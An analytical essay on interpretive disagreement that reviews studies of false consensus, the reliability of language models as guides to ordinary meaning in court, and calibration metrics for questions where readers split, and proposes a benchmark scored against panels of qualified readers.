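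Even the researchers misjudged how participants would answer. Only 72% answered no for the versions the researchers considered clearly not covered, and 89% answered yes for those they considered clearly covered.

The problem extends beyond legal language. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people to compare animals or American politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants also guessed how many of 100 people would agree with them. When actual agreement was about 80% or lower, they expected roughly two-thirds to agree, whatever the true share. People who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 88% of the time, so carelessness explains little of this.

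### How much one's own reading is worth

Expecting two-thirds of people to agree is less foolish than it looks. Suppose a reader has no idea how people divide on a yes-or-no question, and treats every possible share $p$ of yes answers as equally likely. She then notices that her own answer is yes. Her answer is a sample of one, and Bayes' rule gives an expected share of

$$\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{yes}]=\frac{\int_0^1 p^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

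The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this kind of argument in the 1980s. People who know only their own reading should expect most others to share it. Their estimates of agreement will be too high on questions that split people evenly and too low on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Waldon and colleagues found some of these underestimates too. Solan and colleagues chose disputed terms, so even sensible people who didn't know the terms were disputed were likely to overestimate agreement.

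People adjusted their estimates poorly from one question to the next. In Waldon and colleagues' results, when a reading was 10 points more popular, people's estimates of its popularity were only about 2 points higher.

Judges have less excuse, because a clause that has reached court is more likely than most to divide readers. We can represent that knowledge by giving $p$ a Beta$(a,a)$ distribution, which is flat when $a=1$ and concentrates around one half as $a$ grows. The expected agreement with one's own reading is then

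$$\frac{a+1}{2a+1}$$

With $a=1$ this is 67%, and with $a=5$ it is 55%. The judges' estimates in the pollution story averaged 69% to 77%, which is hard to defend when courts had already disagreed about the term. Warning people about false consensus may not help much, because in earlier research that Solan and colleagues describe, people who had just learned about it still showed it.

### Asking about other readers

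A judge who calls a text ambiguous may mean that she is unsure how to read it, or that ordinary readers would disagree about it. She can be confident about one and unsure about the other. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani separated the two in a survey of nearly 1,000 law students for their 2010 paper, *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, whose abstract appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*. Students who cared strongly about the outcome of a case were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous when giving their own opinion. Their answers depended far less on the outcome they preferred when the question was about ordinary readers.

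In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) extended their earlier test of judgments about ambiguity to judgments about meaning, with more than 1,500 law students. They gave the students statutes and facts from Supreme Court cases, asked which side they wanted to win, and told them to set that preference aside when interpreting the text. In one case, the question was whether a seller of child pornography had to know that the performer was a minor. Among students who judged the ordinary meaning for themselves, the share who favoured the defendant's reading ranged from 16% to 89%, depending on which side they wanted to win. The range was only 57% to 63% among students who judged what ordinary readers would think.

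Other cases showed a smaller effect. The researchers coded preferences and readings on a four-point scale and pooled the results. For each step a student's preference moved towards the government, her own reading moved by about 0.53 points, but her judgement of how ordinary readers would read the text moved by only 0.21. Her judgement of the drafters' intent moved by 0.48, nearly as much as her own reading. Students' predictions of court rulings also followed their preferences.

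The students who agreed on roughly 60% were less biased, but they could all have been wrong, since the researchers didn't poll ordinary readers about these statutes. The finding seems to conflict with Solan and colleagues, whose participants projected their own readings onto everyone else. The way the questions were asked may explain the difference. Solan and colleagues asked people for their own reading first and then how many would agree with it. Farnsworth and colleagues put the questions about ordinary meaning and ordinary readers to different students, so a student who judged ordinary readers hadn't first committed to a reading. If that is the reason, a judge should estimate other people's readings before settling on her own.

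### Judge Newsom's chatbots

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta brought language models into this debate in 2024. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a child was injured on an in-ground trampoline that a contractor had installed, and the contractor's insurance covered only "landscaping". The court decided the case on another ground. In a separate opinion, Newsom described asking ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether installing the trampoline counted. The answer was that it could count.

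Newsom argued that models might be good at this because their training data includes so much ordinary English. In the passage that Purushothama and colleagues quote, he says this data ranges from novels and dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads".

Newsom tried again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the length of his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the victim. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question about the phrase ten times each and got 30 slightly different answers. The variation troubled him at first, but he decided it counted in the models' favour, because the answers shared a common core and ordinary people would also vary a little in how they explained the phrase. He proposed using models alongside dictionaries and other tools, not in place of them.

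Treating a model's repeated answers like the answers of many people is mostly wrong, because how much they vary depends on the model's temperature, the same constant $T$ that researchers use to rescale its probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% when $T=1$. The probability of "yes" becomes 84% when $T=0.5$ and 60% when $T=2$, and it approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. An engineer could therefore make closely divided answers unanimous by lowering $T$, without any change in how people read the text. Repeated answers are evidence about people only if someone has shown that they vary as people's answers do on each question.

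Newsom's main question was also poorly suited to the purpose. Asking for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" produces a definition, and Tobia's experiments show that a definition can be a poor predictor of how readers judge particular cases. A better question would be how many of 100 ordinary English speakers would call the trampoline job landscaping, since a poll could at least check the answer.

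### Models against readers

Purushothama and colleagues compared models' answers with those of the people Waldon and colleagues had surveyed. They used all 138 versions of the insurance scenarios, each with about 30 human answers. The 15 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and included open-weight models such as Llama 70B. Most had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers wanted to test Newsom's assumption that reading a huge amount of English is enough preparation for this task.

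The researchers asked each model about every scenario in nine wordings. Some only reversed the options, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". In others, the model had to say whether it agreed or disagreed with a statement, and in the most awkward, whether it disagreed that the policyholder was not covered. The researchers then looked at the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", or to options A and B, as the first word of its answer.

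With the simplest wording, three models each gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios, and the researchers compare them to stopped clocks. In only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario did the model give the same verdict under all nine wordings. The researchers warn that a lawyer could keep rewording the question until a model gave the answer that suited her client.

The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the larger models look worse than they were. On 125 of the 138 scenarios, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings. A single wording that a model regularly misreads prevents unanimity, and the double negative would confuse many people too.

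Some of the inconsistency may have come from answering habits rather than interpretation. A model that always answered "yes" and always picked option A would appear to split five to four on every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in some wordings and "not covered" in others. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, which looks like a habit of answering "yes" rather than doubt about what insurance policies mean.

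To compare the models with people, the researchers took the difference $\Delta$ between a model's probability for "covered" and its probability for "not covered". They then measured how well a linear fit on $\Delta$ predicted the share of people who answered "covered". With the wording that worked best for each model, GPT-4 had the highest $R^2$, at 0.60, so the fit explained 60% of the variation in that share. Llama 70B with instruction training reached 0.52, and none of the smaller models passed 0.3. With a different wording, the Llama 70B model's answers tended to be the opposite of people's, because it misread the negatives.

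For GPT-4, the reported slope and crossing point imply a line of about

$$\text{share answering ``covered''}=0.565+0.26\,\Delta$$

The line predicts that about 83% of people answered that the policy covered the damage when GPT-4 gave that answer a probability of 1 ($\Delta = 1$), and about 31% when GPT-4 gave it a probability of 0 ($\Delta = -1$). GPT-4's probabilities were much too extreme to use directly as estimates of how many people agreed. Purushothama and colleagues never assumed that they could be used this way, and someone with polling data could rescale them.

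In one scenario, a sculptor fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracks and leaks. Her policy covers water damage from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

As a yes-or-no predictor, GPT-4 matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. The researchers set GPT-4's cut-off using the human answers, which a judge would not have. They argue that an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of such a tool. That conclusion seems premature without comparing GPT-4 to a single human reader. In the supposedly clear scenarios, 11% and 28% of participants gave the unexpected answer, so a judge who relied on one person's reading would also have misjudged the majority view fairly often. Tobia's dictionaries and usage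 data misled people in 20% to 35% of cases, though on an easier kind of question.

The workshop abstract *Not ready for the bench* (2025), by the same four researchers, reports the same conclusions. It appears to describe the same experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

These results count against Newsom's argument about training data, but they reveal little about today's models. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the test required it to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Waldon and colleagues had also found that an earlier model predicted consensus poorly from instructions alone, but much better after seeing some of their survey data. Showing a model even a few poll results may therefore improve its predictions more than asking it a cleverer question.

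### The dispute among lawyers

*Generative Interpretation* (2024), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, makes the main case for using models. It argues that models offer courts a cheap way to estimate how people would understand a contract. Even an imperfect model would be good enough, they argue, if it were harder to misuse than the alternatives. A lawyer can already search through dictionaries until she finds a definition that helps her case.

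It is right to compare models with dictionaries, but the evidence on misuse is discouraging. Arbel and Hoffman checked their results with 20 machine-written paraphrases of a question. Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), used 2,000 machine-written paraphrases for each of five of their scenarios. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found considerable sensitivity to wording across different models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer. A dictionary prints the same definition for both sides, and a judge can see which dictionary a lawyer left out, but she can't see the prompts a lawyer tried and discarded.

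Models can change their answers even when the question isn't reworded. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme wrote 500 questions from real cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments. They put each question repeatedly to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, with the temperature set to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible. All three models sometimes picked different winners for the same question. The questions were about who should win, not about ordinary readers, so the variation can't be a sample of public opinion in Newsom's sense.

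James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein replied to the enthusiasts in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025). They argued that model-assisted interpretation has a reliability gap, because its results are brittle, and an epistemic gap, because nobody has shown that it measures what courts want to know. Better engineering could close the reliability gap, but the epistemic gap would remain even if a model never changed its answer. Purushothama and colleagues suggest one reason for the epistemic gap, which is that a model explaining a word may be summarising descriptions of it in dictionaries, textbooks and internet forums rather than working out how people use it.

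Gur-Arieh and colleagues object on grounds of authority. A judge must justify a reading in public and can be reversed on appeal, but a model's developers have no such duty and can change its answers with an update. The objection is strongest when a model makes the final decision, and weaker if a judge publishes the prompt, the model's name and every answer, and then checks the result against a poll.

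### Telling the model which method to use

An answer should sometimes change when the question changes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Andrew Coan and Harry Surden had ChatGPT and Claude decide two recent Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. When the prompt didn't specify a method, the models followed existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When it told them to decide as originalists, who hold that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted, they ruled against both.

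An originalist and a judge who gives more weight to precedent can reach opposite results from the same text, just as a Shafi'i and a Maliki can. A model that changes its answer when the prompt names a different method is therefore not failing in the same way as one that changes its answer when "yes or no" becomes "no or yes". A model that gave the same answer under both methods would probably be ignoring its instructions. Its confidence should be relative to the school or method named, so it could be 90% sure of opposite answers under different methods.

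A model's answer is harder to interpret when the question doesn't specify a method. Following precedent is also a method, and a user who didn't choose it might mistake the result for a neutral reading of the Constitution. Coan and Surden conclude that using a model doesn't spare judges the choice between theories of interpretation, because someone makes that choice when writing the prompt or accepting the model's default.

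Coan and Surden also found that the models reversed themselves when given standard counterarguments. A new argument can be a good reason to change an answer, but a model that had considered both sides should already have allowed for arguments that any constitutional lawyer knows. If such an argument reverses the model's answer, the model had little basis for being confident in its first answer.

### Stable answers and accurate estimates

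Readers split roughly evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle. A model that answers "yes" every time is stable, but a user will suppose that everyone agrees. A model that answers "yes" half of the time and "no" the other half looks unreliable, although its answers match the readers' split. Only a model that reports each time that about half of readers would call a canoe a vehicle is both stable and informative. Yet it would score no higher than the first model on a test that counts how often a model repeats its verdict.

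Stability is worth demanding of the estimate, then, and not necessarily of the verdict. If a model's estimate of agreement is 40% under one wording and 80% under an equivalent one, neither figure deserves much trust. Averaging over several wordings helps with this. Let $b$ be the error that all wordings share and $\sigma$ the spread from one wording to the next. If the wordings' separate errors are independent, the typical error of an average over $n$ of them is

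$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the shared error is 15 points, about the size of people's overestimates in the survey by Waldon and colleagues, and the spread across wordings is 12 points. The answer to a single wording would then typically be off by 19 points, and the average over nine wordings by 15.5. More paraphrases would make the average steadier but could not bring its error below 15 points, and measuring that shared error requires polling readers.

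## How can confidence be scored when readers disagree?

A poll of readers produces shares, such as 70% for one reading and 30% for another. Expected calibration error (ECE) requires a single right answer for each item, and researchers usually count the majority reading as correct. Suppose every item in a test splits readers 70 to 30, and a model reports 0.70 for the majority reading each time, which matches the poll exactly. Its answers all count as correct, so its accuracy is 100%, and the gap between that and its 70% confidence gives an ECE of 0.30. To get an ECE of zero, the model would have to report 1.00 for the majority reading on every item, even though 30% of readers disagree.

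Baan and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and tested it on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a context and a statement. A hundred people judged each pair, deciding whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. When the context described an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and the statement said she was sewing, 35 people chose definitely correct, 34 chose definitely incorrect and 31 chose neither.

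The researchers scored an "oracle" that used the recorded shares as its confidence. Its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an older language model that matched the majority on only 74% of items. The oracle always matched the majority, so its ECE is 1 minus the average majority share, which must have been 75%.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one model on majority answers and another on the share of 100 readers who gave each answer. The model trained on majority answers had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.036 against 0.098, but the other model's probabilities were closer to the readers' shares. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) criticized most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement for still scoring their models against a single correct label.

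### Comparing whole distributions

Baan and colleagues proposed three measures that compare a model's probabilities with the reader distribution, the shares of readers who chose each answer.

One compares entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. It detects a model that is more or less decided than the readers, but not one that favours the wrong answer, because a 70-30 split has the same entropy as a 30-70 split. Another measure counts how often the model ranks all the answers in the same order as the readers do. It treats a 51-49 split like a 99-1 split. The strictest of the three is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities $q$ and the readers' shares $p$:

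$$\mathrm{TVD}(q,p)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c-p_c|$$

When there are two possible answers, the distance is the gap between the share the model reports and the true share. If a model reports 90% for a reading that 70% of readers accept, the distance is 0.20. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026).

Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves. The ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the readers' shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. RoBERTa made fewer very large errors, but also fewer predictions that were almost exactly right. Its ranking score stayed at 0.62, since dividing all the raw scores by one constant can't change their order.

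Fitting the temperature to the readers' shares may not help much either. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying ratings, found that this method improved the Brier score only about a sixth as much as a more flexible correction did. A single temperature lowers the model's confidence on every item without identifying which items divide people.

### Why a distance can reward overclaiming

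Baan and colleagues call their distance measure a proper scoring rule, which would mean that honest reports get the best expected score. This is true if the test records the exact share of all readers who hold each reading, because an honest report then has a distance of zero, but it is false if the test has only a few votes per item.

Suppose there is one vote per item, for answer $y$. The recorded distribution gives 100% to $y$ and nothing to the other answers, so the distance is

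$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl[(1-q_y)+\sum_{c\neq y}q_c\Bigr]=1-q_y$$

Now suppose readers really split 70 to 30, and the model reports $q$ for the majority reading. Its expected distance is

$$0.7(1-q)+0.3q=0.7-0.4q$$

When the true probability is 0.70, scoring by absolute error favors overclaiming, because an honest report of 0.70 has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1.00 has an expected error of 0.30. The Brier score, where lower is also better, favors the honest report. Its expected value for a reported confidence $q$ is $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$, which is 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for the overclaim.

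Collecting more votes on each item weakens the incentive to overclaim but doesn't remove it. With two possible answers, the reported confidence with the smallest expected distance from the recorded share is the median of the shares the test might record. With five readers per item, that median is 80% when the true share is 70%, and 100% when the true share is 90%.

The Brier score doesn't have this problem. Let $\hat p$ be the share recorded from $n$ independent readers. Then

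$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-\hat p)^2\bigr]=(q-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The last term is noise from using a small panel, and the model's report doesn't affect it, so the best report is the true share $p$, however few readers there are. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise found that in practice, when they fitted a temperature with a proper scoring rule, one randomly chosen reader per item worked as well as the full distribution.

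Tao and colleagues also corrected ECE by scoring the model against a randomly drawn reader instead of the majority. If a model reports 0.70 confidence in the majority reading on items that split readers 70 to 30, it matches the drawn reader 70% of the time and its ECE is zero. In a simulation where one group of items had this split, ordinary temperature scaling made the model more confident when it should have made it less confident. This lowered the ECE against the majority from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the ECE against a random reader from 0.063 to 0.096.

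Like ordinary ECE, the repaired version can give a perfect score to a model that reports the same confidence for every item. If half the items split readers 90 to 10 and the other half split them 50 to 50, a model that always reports 0.70 has an ECE of zero, even though its reports don't show which items are more contested. Its expected Brier score against a random reader is 0.21, while a model that reports the true shares gets 0.17.

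### How many readers are enough?

If the true share is $p$ and $n$ experts are polled, the typical sampling error of the recorded share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For ten experts and a true share of 70%, that is about 0.14, so a panel could easily return six or eight votes instead of seven. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 84 experts, more than most schools could supply for a test.

Kohli found that about ten readers per item in the training data gave a model most of its improvement in predicting the share of readers who chose each answer, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people most. A few readers usually reveal the majority view, but it takes many more to measure the size of a minority. That explanation probably applies to statutes and scripture too, though the numbers may not, because they come from one task with three possible answers.

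A small panel can still measure a model's average error quite well. With ten readers on each of 200 items, sampling noise in the average share is only about one percentage point if all the votes are independent. But if the same ten people judge every item, their peculiarities don't average out. For example, a panel stricter than the rest of its school will be stricter throughout. It would be better to recruit more readers and give each only some of the items.

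### Can models predict how readers will split?

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest in which 15 teams predicted disagreement about irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and the kind of sentence pairs that ChaosNLI uses. Teams predicted the share of readers who gave each answer in one task and the answers of particular readers in the other.

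The irony data consisted of short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with about five readers for each. The best system missed the recorded share of readers who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for a baseline that made the same prediction for every item. Even a system that predicted the true share exactly would miss the recorded share by about 17 points on items that split people 70 to 30, because five readers are a small sample. It is therefore unclear from the contest how much systems could still improve.

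The organisers scored the irony predictions by Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, so a system could score better by overclaiming. One team trained its system to minimise Manhattan distance and tied for first place on the irony shares. Earlier rounds had used cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, but the organisers dropped it because other research had found its behaviour counterintuitive. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports both Manhattan distance and a Brier score, which at least lets readers see when the two give conflicting results.

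Predicting individuals' answers was harder on the irony data. The best system was wrong about 29% of the time, compared with 32% for always giving the most common answer. Systems did much better on the sentence pairs, where the same four people had judged all 500 items. The lowest error was 12%, against 34% for the baseline. But those four people had also explained their answers in writing, and the best systems used the explanations, which may have revealed much about the answers.

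The three best systems overall predicted each reader's answer and added up the predictions to get the share of readers giving each answer. The winning team found that examples of a reader's earlier answers helped greatly, while age, gender and other personal details hardly helped. If that holds for religious law, a jurist's past rulings should predict his next one better than his nationality does. The contest did not test predictions for new readers, since every reader in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

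Models that reason at length can be worse than ordinary chat models at predicting how readers will split, even though they can consider several points of view before answering. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models had trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On items where at least a third of readers rejected the majority answer, the reasoning models came closer to the readers' split in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step helped them in 70% of comparisons.

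Ni and colleagues examined 40 items on which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output assumed that everyone would apply the instructions in the same way, while the ordinary model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. The researchers suspect that training on questions with one right answer caused this difference.

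Their result on contested items is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose items where the minority view was held by between a third and a half of readers, so a model that answered "50%" every time, without reading the items, would never have missed by more than 17 points. The prompted models missed by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and method. On randomly chosen items, where always answering "50%" wouldn't work, the results for reasoning models were mixed. The models also date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

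Asking a model to state the share worked far better than asking it for an answer ten times and counting. On contested items, the stated share was closer in 98% of comparisons. This is partly because the model was asked each time for the most likely human answer, and a model that correctly predicts the majority view should give it all ten times. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) found that generating several predictions and selecting the best one, which works well in mathematics, did not carry over to tasks where people disagree.

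### Confidence on contested questions

Models tend to be less confident on questions that divide people, but their confidence doesn't drop enough. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had models mark students' explanations of mathematics problems. Three experts had judged each explanation, and they were unanimous on 90% of the 2,100 decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 91% confidence on the unanimous decisions and 83% on the split ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.051 on the unanimous decisions to 0.209 on the split ones.

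Burleigh points out that the majority label is a doubtful answer key when experts split two to one, so some of the measured error may come from the key. But Haiku was still overconfident. On a split decision, even the best answer matches only two of the three experts, so it would agree with a randomly chosen expert only 67% of the time.

Confidence can also be too low because a question has several good answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. If a model answers "ibuprofen" on some attempts and "acetaminophen" on others, a method that measures agreement between its answers will report low confidence, although both are right. The researchers wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct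 answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy increased from 48% to 62%, but its confidence, measured by agreement, fell from 51% to 36%. The drop was much smaller for an 8B model, probably because it knew fewer of the correct answers.

A model that connects the green light in *The Great Gatsby* with money on one attempt and love on the next may simply know more than one good reading. Wang and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of the different answers. That makes sense if the user wants any acceptable reading, but not if the answers conflict. The Shafi'i and Maliki rulings on the funeral prayer might have a combined probability near 100%, but the user would still not know whether to pray.

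Disagreement between different models may be a better sign that a text is contested. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models repeat the text classification from 14 political science studies, and also did it themselves. They measured disagreement among the models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. In the studies where the three researchers agreed most, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts where the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. An 11-2 split among the models would give roughly 0.250.

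Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. It probably helped that they had written the new rules and already seen the texts, but that makes it harder to explain why several models also agreed with them more. Anyone testing interpretation should therefore define words such as "prescribed" before treating a split vote as a dispute between readers.

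### A test for interpretive questions

In a good test, a model would give two numbers for each claim and each named school: its confidence $c$ that the claim is right by the school's standards, and its estimate $a$ of agreement among the school's qualified readers.

Each item would give the text, the school, the date and the intended sense of any ambiguous word. The test should include settled questions as well as famous disputes. ChaosNLI uses items on which earlier readers had disagreed, and a model could do well on a test like that by hedging every time.

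At least ten readers from each school would answer independently. Each would say what their school holds and, separately, whether they accept the claim themselves. They could also answer that the school has no settled position, so they wouldn't have to choose yes or no when neither is true. The model would estimate the probability of that answer too.

In a second round, the readers would check each other's reasons. One of the LeWiDi datasets already works this way. Four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their choices, then made 7,732 judgements about whether the explanations were valid. Checking reasons helps separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation. A jurist can correct an answer if he misremembered the passage, but keep it if he simply reads the passage differently.

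The two numbers need separate scores:

$$\text{School score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Agreement score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[(a_i-\hat p_i)^2-\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{n-1}\right]$$

Lower is better for both scores. Here $y_i$ is 1 if the claim matches the school's position and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat p_i$ is the share of the $n$ readers who accept it. On average, the subtraction in the agreement score removes the noise of a small panel, but it can make the score for a single item negative. Questions on which the school has no settled position would count only towards the agreement score.

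Suppose the claim is that Hanbalis may pray for an absent person who has already had a funeral. The school's reference position allows this, but suppose only six of ten Hanbali readers accept the claim and the other four follow Ibn Taymiyya. Before the correction for noise, three models might score as follows.

| Model | School-relative confidence | Agreement estimate | School score | Agreement score |
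|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 0.0025 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |

Model B's answers mix up the school's position with a vote among its members. Model C identifies the position correctly but predicts that nearly everyone accepts it, which is the false consensus mistake that judges and laypeople make. A combined score would hide this difference. Each school's results should also stay separate, because averaging them requires weights and there is no neutral way to choose them.

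The scores need a benchmark. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and compared them with all 100, to estimate how closely the best realistic predictor could match the full set. Researchers could similarly test how well half of a Hanbali panel predicts the other half. They could also ask each reader to guess how many colleagues will agree, and compare the model with those guesses.

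For literary questions, only the agreement estimate could be scored, because schools of criticism have no reference books to supply an answer key. Readers should also judge each interpretation of the green light separately instead of picking one, since many will accept both money and love. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, and each interpretation could be scored as its own yes-or-no question with the Brier score.

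### Agreement is not truth

Someone who thinks that God has a single ruling on the funeral prayer, or who agrees with Dworkin about hard cases, will object that a poll only measures popularity. They are right, because a ruling that 70% of jurists accept doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being correct.

According to *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), a vote share works as a probability only if it matches how often the answer is right. For example, among all the questions on which 60% of people choose the leading answer, that answer would have to be right 60% of the time. Researchers can check this for trivia, but not for God's rulings, because they have no independent way to confirm which answer is right.

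The share of votes for an answer can understate or overstate the probability that it is right. Suppose 11 jurists reason independently about a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and neither answer is more likely beforehand. If they split seven to four, the majority's share is 64%, but its chance of being right is about 77%. If all 11 instead repeat what one teacher told them, their unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than that teacher's opinion. In practice, nobody knows how reliable or independent the jurists are, so no formula can convert their votes into a probability of truth.

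The agreement estimate is still useful as long as it isn't called accuracy. A Hanbali can learn from it that her teacher's view is a minority one, and a judge can learn that ordinary readers will probably disagree. It would be a poor training target by itself, because a model could improve its score by learning which readings are popular without learning the arguments for them.

The objection also applies to school-relative confidence. If researchers took the panel's majority view as the school's position, they would score any error shared by most of the panel as correct. They should therefore base the answer key on the school's recognised sources and let a reader who cites a better source overturn the majority in the second round.

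### Who is a qualified reader?

Who should be on the panel depends on the claim. For the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", any competent speaker of English qualifies, and a panel of law professors would be a mistake. For Shafi'i law, the panel should consist of people the school recognises as able to teach it or issue fatwas.

Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 online workers classify some of the texts. The workers agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. This is a good reason not to use untrained workers to apply a technical set of rules, but it doesn't justify replacing them in a study of how ordinary people read, where their answers are what the researchers are trying to measure.

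Organisers can also create agreement by choosing who takes part. If they left out every Hanbali who follows Ibn Taymiyya, the panel would be nearly unanimous about the funeral prayer. They should choose readers by training or standing, not by opinion, and publish the criteria before anyone answers. Where members of a school dispute who belongs to it, the organisers could report separate results for a narrow panel and a broad one. If 90% of one panel accepts a claim and 60% of the other does, the organisers need to tell the model which panel to predict.

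Even a well-chosen panel can contain distinct groups. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that treating all readers as samples from one distribution is a simplification. If everyone trained at one seminary accepts a reading and only 40% of those trained at another do, 70% of a panel drawn equally from both will accept it. That figure describes neither seminary, so the test should record where each reader trained and publish each group's votes separately.

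## What can be tested without a panel of readers?

Recruiting ten qualified readers for every school would be slow and expensive, and a small school may not have ten available. Some questions can be settled without a panel, when a court rules on the disputed clause or someone finds an older copy of the text. For other questions, researchers can look for contradictions among a model's answers, or compare what people say with what they expect others to say.

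### Later rulings

Researchers can record a model's probabilities for pending cases and score them once the courts have ruled. Oliver Wendell Holmes would have called this a test of legal knowledge itself, because in *The Path of the Law* (1897) he defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He largely agreed with an imagined "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him, not about moral principles.

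Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model to make such predictions by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, on US Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case in the 2024 term, the model read material from the briefs, the lower court's decision and the oral argument, then gave the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. These are the percentages of correct predictions for that term.

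| Forecaster | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74 | 82 |
| Players of FantasySCOTUS, a prediction game | 81 | 76 |
| A 2017 algorithm, rerun on facts known at argument | 68 | 73 |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65 | 73 |

The model's lead over the human crowd is about three cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), FantasySCOTUS covered 55 cases in the 2024 term, and the crowd got 83% right the term before. The winner's points correspond to 484 correct votes out of 495. Players have an advantage, though, because they can wait until just before the decision to predict it.

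Stiglitz also reports calibration, which earlier forecasters of the Court did not. The model had a Brier score of 0.17 on votes, compared with 0.35 for predicting reversal with certainty every time. A harder baseline, putting 65% on reversal every time, would have scored about 0.23, so the improvement is real but moderate. The model's expected calibration error was 0.058. With 501 votes spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically score between 0.04 and 0.05 by chance, so the test could hardly have shown much better calibration.

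However, forecasters can predict judges' decisions without understanding the law. In 2002, 83 law professors and appellate lawyers competed against an algorithm whose only inputs were six facts about each case, such as the type of petitioner and whether the lower court's decision leaned left or right. Stiglitz reports that the algorithm predicted 75% of the cases correctly and the experts 59%. His own model was most accurate on cases decided in June, predicting 90% correctly, although these include many of the term's most controversial. He suggests that the justices divide along familiar ideological lines in those cases. A forecaster may therefore be 95% confident because the justices' politics are clear, even though the text is unclear.

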